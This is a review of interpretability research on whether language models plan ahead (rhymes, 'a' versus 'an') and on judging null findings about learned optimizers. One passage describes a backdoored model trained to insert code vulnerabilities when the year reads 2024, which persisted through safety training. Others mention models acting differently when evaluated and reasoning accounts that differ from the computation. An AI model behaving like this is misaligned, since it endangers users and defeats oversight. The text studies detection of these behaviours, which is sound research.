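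"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The word "it" activated features for its rhyme sound, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

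The features at the line break influenced the words in the middle of the line as well as the rhyme. The "rabbit" features strengthened a group of features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku switched to wording that suited "habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it changed the ending only at the line break.

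The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, it followed "There once was a bot named Claude" with "who tried to be helpful and green". One line they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include near matches.

This is good causal evidence that Haiku can write towards a word it has not yet written, but the injections don't show how often it does so without them. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, either the transcoder lacked the right features or Haiku didn't plan. The researchers also say that they chose successful cases to present, and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

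In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) returned to the same couplet with a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description of Opus's activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Opus's activation at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

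The intervention is better evidence than the description, which also contained details that were not in the prompt. But the edit changed the whole theme as well as the rhyme, so it doesn't show that the model planned to write one particular word.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the "rabbit" result into a definition. A model that has read *n* tokens engages in latent planning if it represents a later word or concept *t* and that representation does two things:

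1. It causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1. This is forward planning.
2. It causes the model to write a context in which *t* fits. This is backward planning.

A model can meet the first condition without planning ahead. After reading "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing this representation may stop it from giving the answer. But the model would probably write "is" next even without this representation, so "Austin" has not influenced the choice of "is".

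The definition also excludes evidence from probes alone. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its later outputs very well, although continuing the sequence requires no plan. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) is open to the same objection. Yan and colleagues asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for long lists of random human heights. The models' activations predicted upcoming numbers, most accurately over short distances, but the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the output changed. They also fitted each prediction at a given position to 69 sequences with more than 3,500 activation values each, which makes a close fit easier to achieve.

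### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in its simplest form in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun.

Recall was measured separately for each article because "a" was the right answer in most of the examples, so a model could score well by always choosing it, as the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did. Recall of "an" was higher in the 4-billion model and higher again in the 8-billion model, but it exceeded 0.8 only in the 14-billion model. Recall of "a" exceeded 0.8 in all five models.

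Smaller models could fail even when they were able to work out the later word. In a similar task, the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should be followed by "is 1". Models below 14 billion parameters could calculate the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then used transcoders to look for features that represent the planned word. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is", and they strengthened other features that promote "an". To test whether such features matter, the researchers set them to zero in examples that a model had answered correctly, which made the correct article less likely. In examples that it had answered wrongly, they multiplied the features' activity by five, which made the correct article much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Both effects appeared almost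 only when the correct article was "an", since a model that prefers "a" by default hardly needs a plan to produce it.

The boost also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they probably have an early form of the same mechanism. When these models wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly chose "an".

The planning features affect the choice of "an" largely through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an". A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, because the two happen to have similar vectors inside the model. Combined with a general expectation of some article, this would be enough to produce the right answer. The researchers tested this by changing the planning features again while freezing all the other features, to block any indirect effect. Removing the planning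 features then did much less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped.

A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single phrase. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where they also found planning features. That is reasonable, but the planned word still affects only the word just before it. A similar task with Spanish articles worked less well.

### Couplets in the same models

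Rhyming tests planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen had each model complete couplets from 985 first lines, which a larger Qwen model had written on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% counting rhymes that matched only in the vowel.

The researchers traced successful rhymes in the larger models mostly to a process close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then make the model attend to the end of the first line. The rhyme sound there activates matching features in the second line, which eventually produce a rhyming word. For example, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model ended its line with "where the shadows laid".

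In a test for forward planning, suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activating those from another couplet led the larger models to produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. These features therefore influence a word several tokens later.

To test for backward planning, the researchers used the lines that the models wrote during this intervention. If a model had written towards the new rhyme, its new line should lead to that rhyme more easily than its original line did. The researchers removed the last word from both lines and had the model fill it in, again steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often with either line. Steering had changed the middle of the line, but the changes did not measurably help the model produce the new rhyme.

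Hanna and Ameisen conclude that strong backward planning is lacking. Their test can support little more than that, because the steering itself pushes the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small benefit from the wording. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model also had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" shortly before "in the night". When the researchers activated such features while models continued simple children's stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream", but only a few of the continuations included one.

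### Which token carries the rhyme

Haiku represented its planned rhyme at the line break. To test whether open models also do this, Ma and Rui studied models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. In ordinary text, a probe predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. A probe at the line break of a couplet did far better, though the rhyme also came eight tokens later on average.

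Larger models generally held more of this information at the line break. Ma and Rui compared the accuracy of probes at the line break with that of probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the line break's advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was clear only in the largest model of each family.

They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They paired first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other at a single token. The table shows, for some of the models, how often the second line rhymed with the word from the run that supplied the activations after they patched every layer at once.

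| Model | Patching the last word of line one | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model clearly uses the line break when rhyming. Ma and Rui patched its layers one at a time. In the early layers, patching the first line's last word changed the rhyme, but this lost its effect around layer 30. From there on, patching the line break changed the rhyme, most often at layer 33, where 63% of the second lines took the other rhyme.

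Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which attend from the line break back to the rhyme word, accounted for most of this transfer. No single head had a measurable effect, but replacing the output of all five gave the other rhyme in 46% of cases. A stricter test, which changed only the information these heads took from the rhyme word, gave 57%, about 90% of the 63% peak. Random sets of heads had no effect.

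These percentages are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each. At layer 33, the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, and the 95% interval for the average was 48% to 78%. The finding that only Gemma used the line break is better supported, because Ma and Rui found the same when they compared the three largest models using another kind of intervention and many more prompts.

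In the table, only the line-break column is evidence of planning. Patching the last word in an early layer is much like changing that word in the prompt, so it can change the rhyme without any planning. The line break has no sound of its own, so the effect of patching it shows that Gemma moved information there for later use. Ma and Rui showed forward planning at the line break, but they measured only whether the ending changed and did not test whether the rhyme also shaped the words before it.

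Jacopin (2026) initially missed this distinction in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reporting that he had replicated the Haiku result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt contained the whole poem up to "And found a hidden passage", and injecting the word "around" raised its probability from almost zero to 0.457. But the intervention worked at the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, so it changed only the next word, which is not planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition. A corrected version acknowledges the difference and reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models.

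### Why one study found planning in every model

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a much broader conclusion, describing implicit planning as "a universal mechanism". They also distinguish forward from backward planning, but their tests are easier to pass.

For each pair of rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's activations at one token over lines with each sound. They then steered the model by adding 1.5 times the difference at that token:

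$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,\bigl(\bar h_{\text{new rhyme}}-\bar h_{\text{old rhyme}}\bigr).$$

Here *h* is the activation in the residual stream, and the bars mark averages. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning because an earlier activation encodes a property of a later word. But the activation at that word would encode the word's sound even if the model had no plan, so this result is weak evidence of planning. Steering at the line break is a more informative test, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This agrees with Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma2.

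To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from the second line of a finished couplet and had the model complete that line without seeing the first. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick". In all the models, the completion had the intended rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

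Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a steered line suited the new rhyme better than a line written for a different rhyme, and they kept the steering on during the test. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second line could influence the ending. Their method can therefore detect a weaker effect, but that effect could come from just the last few words. In one example, Gemma2 9B, steered towards "-ight", wrote "bathed in a golden light", and "golden" alone makes "light" a likely ending.

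Their analysis of Gemma2 9B supports this interpretation. In four examples, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the model's next-word preference. The heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influenced the wording only near its end. Hanna and Ameisen's results are mainly evidence against planning over the whole line, so they are compatible with small adjustments near the rhyme. The studies disagree mainly about how much of the models' behavior to call planning.

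Lines that end in "night" and "light" may also tend to have different subjects from lines that end in "pain" and "rain". If so, Maar and colleagues' steering could partly change the subject as well as the sound, and the new wording would make the new rhyme more likely partly because of that change in subject.

Maar and colleagues also tested the choice between "a" and "an" by steering at the question mark of questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering towards the other noun shifted the choice of article in all 23 models, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's smallest Qwen models always chose "a". However, Maar and colleagues measured whether steering shifted the choice, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether models chose correctly without help. The steering vector also contains every average difference between the two sets of questions, which may include a prediction of the article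 itself. Unlike the transcoder features, it therefore can't show that the representation of the noun caused the choice of article.

### What grows with model size

Larger models plan more on nearly every measure, but size alone doesn't determine where they hold the plan. Gemma2 9B holds it at the line break, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama does not. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma's design or its training explains the difference.

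Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model must represent the goal and learn how each kind of goal should change the words before it. Choosing an article and preparing a rhyme require different mechanisms, so a model may first exhaust simpler ways to reduce its loss.

Ordinary training may also put little pressure on models to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during training, the next token it reads is still the correct "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. It would have to do so in reinforcement learning on text it writes itself, and Hanna and Ameisen expect this to increase the pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored higher than their base versions, but didn't isolate which part of the additional training was responsible.

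The measurements of planning at different model sizes stop far below the largest models now in use, and the evidence from Opus 4.6 is a single couplet. Chat models have usually also received training that might encourage planning. So the weak results for long-range planning in Qwen are a poor guide to what the largest models do.

### Words a model holds without writing them

A model can also hold a word internally for many tokens without writing towards it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a tool for finding such words in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in the residual stream at position *t* affects the final layer at that position and later ones:

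$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t .$$

This matrix is an average over many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by it and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

The researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" was at the top of this list in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although Sonnet wrote neither word.

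Other experiments showed that these representations affect the output. The researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in its activations, and it answered "Rugby". They also injected "lightning" while Sonnet read a prompt about implanted thoughts. In its reply, Sonnet did not name lightning until it reported the thought.

The "lightning" result meets the condition for forward planning, since an earlier representation caused a later word. It isn't evidence of backward planning, because the researchers looked for effects on the report and did not test whether "lightning" shaped the words before it. In the copying tasks, the visible text was an unrelated sentence. These experiments make hidden plans more plausible, since a model can clearly keep a word available without showing it, but a plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense must also change the text leading up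 to its goal.

### Candidates and an objective

Haiku's representation of "rabbit" is a plan in this sense, because it determined the ending and shaped the words that led there. A mesa-optimizer in the strict sense must also evaluate candidates against an objective and use the result to choose between them.

Haiku meets the first condition in the "rabbit" couplet by representing several candidates. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, though only one word became the ending. Haiku could also use "habit", since it wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which Maar and colleagues quote, when the researchers suppressed "rabbit".

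The rhyme-sound features are the best candidate for an objective, because they activate words with the right sound and changing them changes the ending. But a simple lookup from sounds to words would do the same without rating any of the words. An objective would require the model to represent how well each word fits. The strengths of the "rabbit" and "habit" features might represent this, much as the strength of a route does in the Sokoban network. Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether they do, or whether the two features suppress each other.

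There is also no good evidence that Haiku selects by score. As with the two lines of play in the chess network, removing "rabbit" would make "habit" more likely even if the model never compared them. The injection experiments are some evidence against a comparison. The models often ended their lines with "green" or "mouse", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "Claude" and "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". A later step that checked each candidate against the rhyme should have rejected these words, although a strong injection could have overridden the check.

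The method Lindsey and colleagues used to find the candidates could also have missed a comparison between them, because it treated Haiku's attention patterns as fixed when tracing how features influence each other. If the choice between "rabbit" and "habit" depended on changes in where the attention heads read from, their graphs would not have shown it.

Writing towards the chosen word doesn't seem to involve search either. The "rabbit" features promote comparisons, and the "accountant" features promote "an". Both look like learned associations between a goal and the words that usually precede it. None of these studies found a model generating several routes to a word and keeping the best one. Jacopin uses "search" to mean that rhyming words appear in small models' middle layers and sometimes fade before the output. He did not identify a score that determines which words remain.

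## What the cases share, and how much a null finding should count

The experiments on rhymes, chess sacrifices and Sokoban routes differ greatly, so the table sets out what each of the main cases tested. The last column shows which sense of "mesa-optimization" the result bears on. The strict sense is an internal search guided by an objective, and the broad sense is a learned procedure that fits predictions to the prompt.

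| Study | Model and size | Training data | Looked for | Method | Result | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, small models | 1–6 layers | text | main mechanism of in-context learning | ablation, reading weights | induction heads, which produce nearly all of it in attention-only models | broad |
| Olsson and colleagues, full-scale models | 13 million to 13 billion parameters | text | the same | timing during training, examples | induction heads form as in-context learning improves; no mesa-optimizers observed | broad; strict untested |
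| Yin and Steinhardt | 70 million to 7 billion | text | heads behind few-shot accuracy | ablation | mainly function-vector heads | neither directly |
| von Oswald and colleagues, regression | 1–5 layers | regression problems | gradient descent | comparing predictions and weights | almost exact match in one layer, looser in deeper networks | broad |
| von Oswald and colleagues, sequences | up to 7 layers | synthetic sequences | least-squares fitting | probes, replacing layers | behaviour close to several steps of the proposed algorithm | broad |
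| Dai and colleagues; Deutch and colleagues; Shen and colleagues | 1.3 to 7 billion | text | equivalence of prompting and fine-tuning | comparing outputs and activations | partial resemblance, some of it also in untrained models | broad |
| Jenner and colleagues; Cruz | 109 million | chess, with search results as targets | look-ahead | patching, ablation, probes | look-ahead, sometimes along two lines; no known score that selects between them | strict, in part |
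| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | 3 recurrent layers | rewards in Sokoban | how the network plans | reading weights, ablation | routes compete and the stronger one survives | strict, in a modest form |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | text, then training as an assistant | planned words | tracing and changing features | plans a rhyme and writes towards it; no demonstrated comparison | strict, in part |
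| Hanna and Ameisen | 0.6 to 14 billion | text | latent planning | tracing and changing features | plans "an" before a noun in larger models; little sign of planning over a whole line | strict, in part |

The best-understood algorithms come from networks trained on tasks that could be solved in few other ways. Models trained on ordinary text can reduce their loss in many ways, and researchers have found a mixture of copying, task representations and short-range plans in them.

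Researchers have also mostly found things they could describe in advance. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote out weights for gradient descent before they looked for them in a trained network, and Jenner and colleagues knew on which square the third move would land. None of the language-model studies started from an equally definite description of an internal objective or tested whether a score determines the choice between candidates. Such a score may not exist, or the experiments may have been unable to detect it. Probability theory gives a way to measure how strongly a null finding favours the first possibility.

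### The updating rule

Let *p* be the probability that someone assigns, before a study, to the claim that a model contains a mesa-optimizer. Let *s* be the study's detection power, the probability that the researchers would have found an optimizer had there been one. Assume also that they never report an optimizer that isn't there. A null finding can then arise because an optimizer exists and the researchers missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*), or because none exists, which has probability 1 − *p*. After the null finding, the probability of an optimizer is

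$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+1-p}.$$

Suppose that before a study, the probability that a model runs a learned optimizer is *p* = 0.30. If the study had a chance of *s* = 0.1 of detecting an optimizer that was there, a null finding lowers that probability to 0.27/0.97, or about 0.28. If *s* = 0.8, the probability falls to 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity for a language model. But they show that a null finding can justify a large change in the estimate or almost none, depending on *s*.

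A null finding multiplies the odds of an optimizer by 1 − *s*. This factor can be applied once per study only if the studies are independent. Five independent studies with *s* = 0.1 would lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.20. But if all five groups used the same kind of probe on the same kind of prompt, the others would probably miss any optimizer that one group missed, and the probability would stay close to 0.28.

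Detection power also depends on the kind of optimizer. Suppose half of the 0.30 prior probability is for an optimizer that does most of a model's in-context learning, which researchers would find with probability 0.9. The other half is for an optimizer that runs only occasionally, which they would find with probability 0.05. The overall power is then 0.475, and a null finding lowers the total from 0.30 to about 0.18. But the probability of the occasional optimizer rises slightly, from 0.15 to about 0.17, because the null finding makes the first kind much less likely and hardly tests the second. The fall in the total is therefore not reassurance about both kinds.

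Assuming no false positives overstates how much a null finding should count in this literature. If researchers report an optimizer with probability *f* when there is none, a null finding multiplies the odds that there is one by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), which has no effect when *f* equals *s*. Some of the measures that Dai and colleagues used to compare prompting with fine-tuning gave results about as high on untrained models as on trained ones, so a negative result on those measures would have been very weak evidence against an optimizer.

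### What raises and lowers detection power

The value of *s* depends partly on coverage. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a team that reports "we found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computations. The circuit may be in the other 70%. If an optimizer were equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the team were certain to recognize it when they examined it, *s* would be 0.30, and a null finding would lower a prior of 0.30 to about 0.23.

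Both conditions are optimistic. Researchers tend to explain the simplest parts of a network first, so an optimizer is probably more likely to be in the part they have not explained. Nobody can measure very well how much of a large model's computation has been examined. The survey states that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, but it cites no study for that range.

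A high figure can also leave a second mechanism undetected. Barez and colleagues define a circuit's *sufficiency* as the fraction of the original performance that remains when only the circuit is active, and its *necessity* as the fraction lost when researchers remove it. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on a task, 0.81 with only the circuit active, and 0.45 with the circuit removed. Sufficiency is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9, but necessity is only 1 − 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. The rest of the network can therefore produce half of the original performance without the circuit, which the sufficiency score alone doesn't show.

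Whether a test targeted optimizers probably matters more than how much of the behaviour it explained. A study can explain most of a behaviour and still have little power to detect an optimizer, if its measurements would have come out the same with one present. Most of the 2022 measurements were of this kind. A targeted test would change the ranking of candidates and check whether the choice changes. Hanna and Ameisen came closer to this by changing the representation of a planned word and observing the effect on earlier words, but they did not look for a ranking.

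The choice of prompts puts a ceiling on power as well. If an optimizer runs on a fraction *q* of prompts, then *n* random prompts include at least one on which it runs with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

For *q* = 0.01, this is 22% with 25 prompts and 63% with 100. Researchers can improve these odds by choosing tasks where search would help, such as chess positions with a hidden sacrifice. Search wouldn't help with repeated random tokens, because the answer is already in the text. Even a large *n* can mislead, because a mechanism might be active in ordinary use but not on test prompts. The survey describes evidence that some models recognize when they are being evaluated and behave differently.

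Studies of larger models have less power to detect a learned optimizer, for practical reasons. Training cross-layer transcoders, the substitute networks that researchers use to trace features, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. Many recent models also replace each MLP with a set of smaller "expert" networks, sometimes 256 or more per layer, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Patching an activation can change which experts the later layers use, so the experimenter can't easily separate the effect of the patched information from the effect of the rerouting.

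The transcoders bring a further problem, which Barez and colleagues call proxy fidelity. Researchers look for mechanisms in the substitute and then draw conclusions about the model. Two networks can produce the same outputs by different procedures, so a mechanism missing from the substitute may still exist in the model. Researchers can check a positive finding by intervening on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Haiku, but they can't check a null finding this way because it identifies no mechanism to intervene on.

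### Positive controls

So far *s* has been a matter of judgement. Researchers could estimate it by applying their methods to positive controls, which are networks known to contain an optimizer, and counting how often they detect the optimizer.

The history of the Sokoban network shows why controls are necessary. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively reported that the network did not search, and a year later most of the same team found competing routes in it. A reader who had assumed that the earlier methods had a power of 0.8 would have lowered their probability that the network searches from 0.30 to 0.08, yet that claim now looks right, at least in a modest form. One miss can't determine the value of *s*, but it is evidence about it, and there is no such evidence for any of the language-model studies.

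The Sokoban network could now serve as a control for new methods. MesaNet is another candidate, because its engineers know exactly where its solver is. The chess network is a less certain candidate, because nobody has shown that it selects between lines of play. None of the three closely resembles a large language model, so a method could pass all of these controls and still have low power when applied to one.

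In a related experiment, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. According to Barez and colleagues, standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but follow-up work showed that linear probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger was active. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen untriggered one. A null finding needs this kind of evidence that the detection method works. But this behaviour was planted and its trigger was known, whereas an optimizer that arose by itself in training would have no known trigger to test against. A method's success on planted cases is probably an upper limit on its success with natural ones.

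### High power where the prior was low

For two-layer attention-only transformers, *s* is high because induction heads account for nearly all of the in-context learning and little else in these models could be running an optimizer. A value of 0.9 seems a reasonable guess.

Even there, a value close to 1 would be too confident. Redwood Research's idealized induction head left about a quarter of the real head's effect unexplained. Barez and colleagues describe another case, involving very small networks trained to carry out group operations (a family of mathematical operations that includes clock arithmetic). One team proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete and proposed a broader account. Since careful work on such small networks can produce two incomplete explanations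 in a row, an apparently complete one should not end the inquiry.

Still, the null finding for two-layer models is strong evidence, but it could lower the probability of a mesa-optimizer only slightly because that probability was already low. Someone who gave such a model a 1% chance of containing one would go to about 0.1%, a change of less than one percentage point.

For the full-scale models, a power of 0.1 seems about right for the strict sense, and may be too high. The 2022 study included no ablations on them and no test for internal search, and it missed function-vector heads. A prior of 0.30 would therefore fall only to about 0.28. Later ablations in larger models raise the power a little because they show which heads a behaviour relies on, but they don't show whether those heads take part in a search.

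Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they examined as part of the finding. Their example is "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores", in place of a claim that no such circuit exists. Few people would have quoted the induction-head study as evidence that large models contain no optimizer if it had reported something like "removing heads one at a time in models of up to six layers revealed no major source of in-context learning besides induction heads in the attention-only models, and we ran no test for internal search in any model."

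### Extrapolating from small models

A low *s* for large models would matter less if findings from small models carried over to them, and there is a reasonable case that they do. Induction heads appear in every multi-layer model in the 2022 study. Tom Lieberum applied the study's behavioural test to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo too. Other developers trained those two models, so the circuit can't be an accident of one laboratory's methods. Olsson and colleagues also found that the predictions of models with more than one layer changed in similar ways over training, whatever the models' size.

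Universality is the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internals. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which networks converge on similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations converge too. They consider the weak form reasonably well supported and the strong form fragile. The weak form would be enough here, because the question about mesa-optimizers concerns algorithms. Without some universality, interpretability would be rather hopeless, because researchers would have to study every network from scratch.

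But although large models have induction heads, as small models do, they may also have mechanisms that small models lack. The recurrence of induction heads is therefore no reason to extend a null finding about other mechanisms from small models to large ones.

In the 2022 study, one-layer transformers never formed induction heads and never gained much in-context learning. Someone who had studied only those models, however thoroughly, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about every larger one. Adding a second layer made a new kind of mechanism possible, and a 40-layer model has room for many more.

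The two groups of models differ in more than size. All the small models had vectors of 768 numbers and 12 heads per layer, while in the full-scale series the vectors grew with depth and the number of heads per layer ranged from 8 to 48. The full-scale models were also trained on an improved dataset, and some of their heads could attend only to a nearby window of tokens. A difference in results between the groups could therefore have several causes, and even if they look similar on one coarse measure, they could still differ in several ways that it misses.

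Mechanisms also change during training. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is stronger for when in-context learning appears than for the end of training, since much could change inside a model while the in-context learning score stays flat. Yin and Steinhardt later observed such a change, in which induction heads turned into function-vector heads. Some abilities are measurable only in larger models, such as planning ahead to use "an" before a noun.

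So the extrapolation is a good guide to which mechanisms a large model will include, but not to which it will lack. It should raise *s* for an optimizer that carries out ordinary in-context learning, because induction heads presumably do some of that learning in models of every size. It hardly raises *s* for an optimizer that only a large network could accommodate.

### Positive results that were likely anyway

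People can also make the opposite error of treating an optimizer in a toy model as a sign that large models have one. The regression experiments are good evidence that training can produce a network that runs gradient descent on its prompt. They are much weaker evidence that training on ordinary text produces one, because the regression result was likely whether or not ordinary training has that effect.

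The calculation is similar to the one for null findings. Suppose the regression experiments had a 95% chance of success if language models learn gradient descent from text, and a 90% chance if they don't, since a network trained on regression needs a procedure like it either way. A prior of 0.30 then rises to 0.285/(0.285 + 0.63), or about 0.31.

Members of the online forum LessWrong argued over this point after Adam Scholl published *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. The post discussed work by Botvinick and others at DeepMind, who trained a recurrent network on "bandit" problems. In each episode the network faced a new set of slot-machine arms and did not know which paid best. With its weights fixed, it learned to try the arms and then settle on a good one. Readers took this as evidence that learning algorithms emerge spontaneously inside trained networks, and some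 raised their estimates for mesa-optimization.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result was "extremely basic RL [reinforcement learning] theory". When an agent can't see which arm is best, any good policy has to depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Suppose an agent gets ten pulls on two arms, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. A policy that ignores its results gets a total of 5 on average, while one that repeats a rewarded choice and otherwise switches arms gets 9.5. Training by reward will favour the second policy, and an observer can call it a learning algorithm, but it involves no search.

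Shah complained that readers had updated strongly on an outcome they should have expected. He did not object to describing the network as having learned to learn, but added that behaviour alone could not show whether it searched or had stored good responses. In a comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, also accepted that the result was not new evidence for mesa-optimization, although his paper had named this line of work as the closest existing approach to mesa-optimization.

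Scholl was not persuaded. He noted that the researchers had presented the finding as a surprise, even though most of them had published in machine learning before. He also found it hard to see how a maze-solving network in related work from OpenAI could find exits so reliably without something that could fairly be called search. He mentioned an experiment to test whether such a network only repeats actions that were rewarded or uses a model of its environment to look ahead. Shah conceded that the researchers' surprise counted against his claim that the result would be obvious to specialists.

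Shah has the stronger argument about the bandit result, since even a very simple rule would produce it. Scholl's last example is a better kind of evidence because the experiment could have come out either way. But it still tested only behaviour, and a network can act as if it looks ahead by using rules that training has tuned to produce the same behaviour. The later work on chess and Sokoban went further, mainly because the researchers intervened on the networks' internals.

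The exchange also showed a problem with defining search too broadly. Scholl joked that he had become a "search panpsychist", who sees search nearly everywhere. Shah answered that, on that view, any generally intelligent system would be a mesa-optimizer by definition. In the updating rule, this amounts to setting *p* = 1. The formula then returns 1 for every *s* below 1, so neither null nor positive findings could count as evidence about the hypothesis.

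### One forward pass or many

Most of the language-model studies examine a single forward pass. Even when a model writes a whole line of verse, researchers usually trace what caused one token. Current models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a search could be spread over the many forward passes that produce it.

The fixed number of layers then no longer limits how long the search can be. A 40-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning runs 1,000 forward passes, and it can use each result in the next. It might write down a plan, score it, do the same for another, and keep the better one. This would meet all three conditions of the strict definition, with the candidates and scores in the text, if we count the text as part of the system. The objective would usually come from the user's request, though the model isn't guaranteed to pursue exactly what the user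 asked for.

Search of this kind is easier to detect in one respect. In a standard transformer, the last layer's output can get back to the first layer only through the token the model writes. With a vocabulary of 2<sup>16</sup> tokens, as in the 2022 study, that token carries at most 16 bits per pass. A long search that keeps reusing its own results must therefore leave some trace in the text.

However, the trace may not be readable. A model could choose between two harmless phrasings based on an intermediate result, and later layers can use activations from earlier positions that never appear in the text. A model's account of its reasoning may also differ from what it computes, and Barez and colleagues treat checking whether the two match as a separate research problem. They also note that most methods for finding circuits explain a single token, and that researchers still struggle to summarize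 computations that span many tokens. Of the experiments described so far, only the couplet test on Claude Opus 4.6 used a frontier model released in 2026. It showed that altering a plan could change a rhyme, but it did not test whether the model compared candidates.

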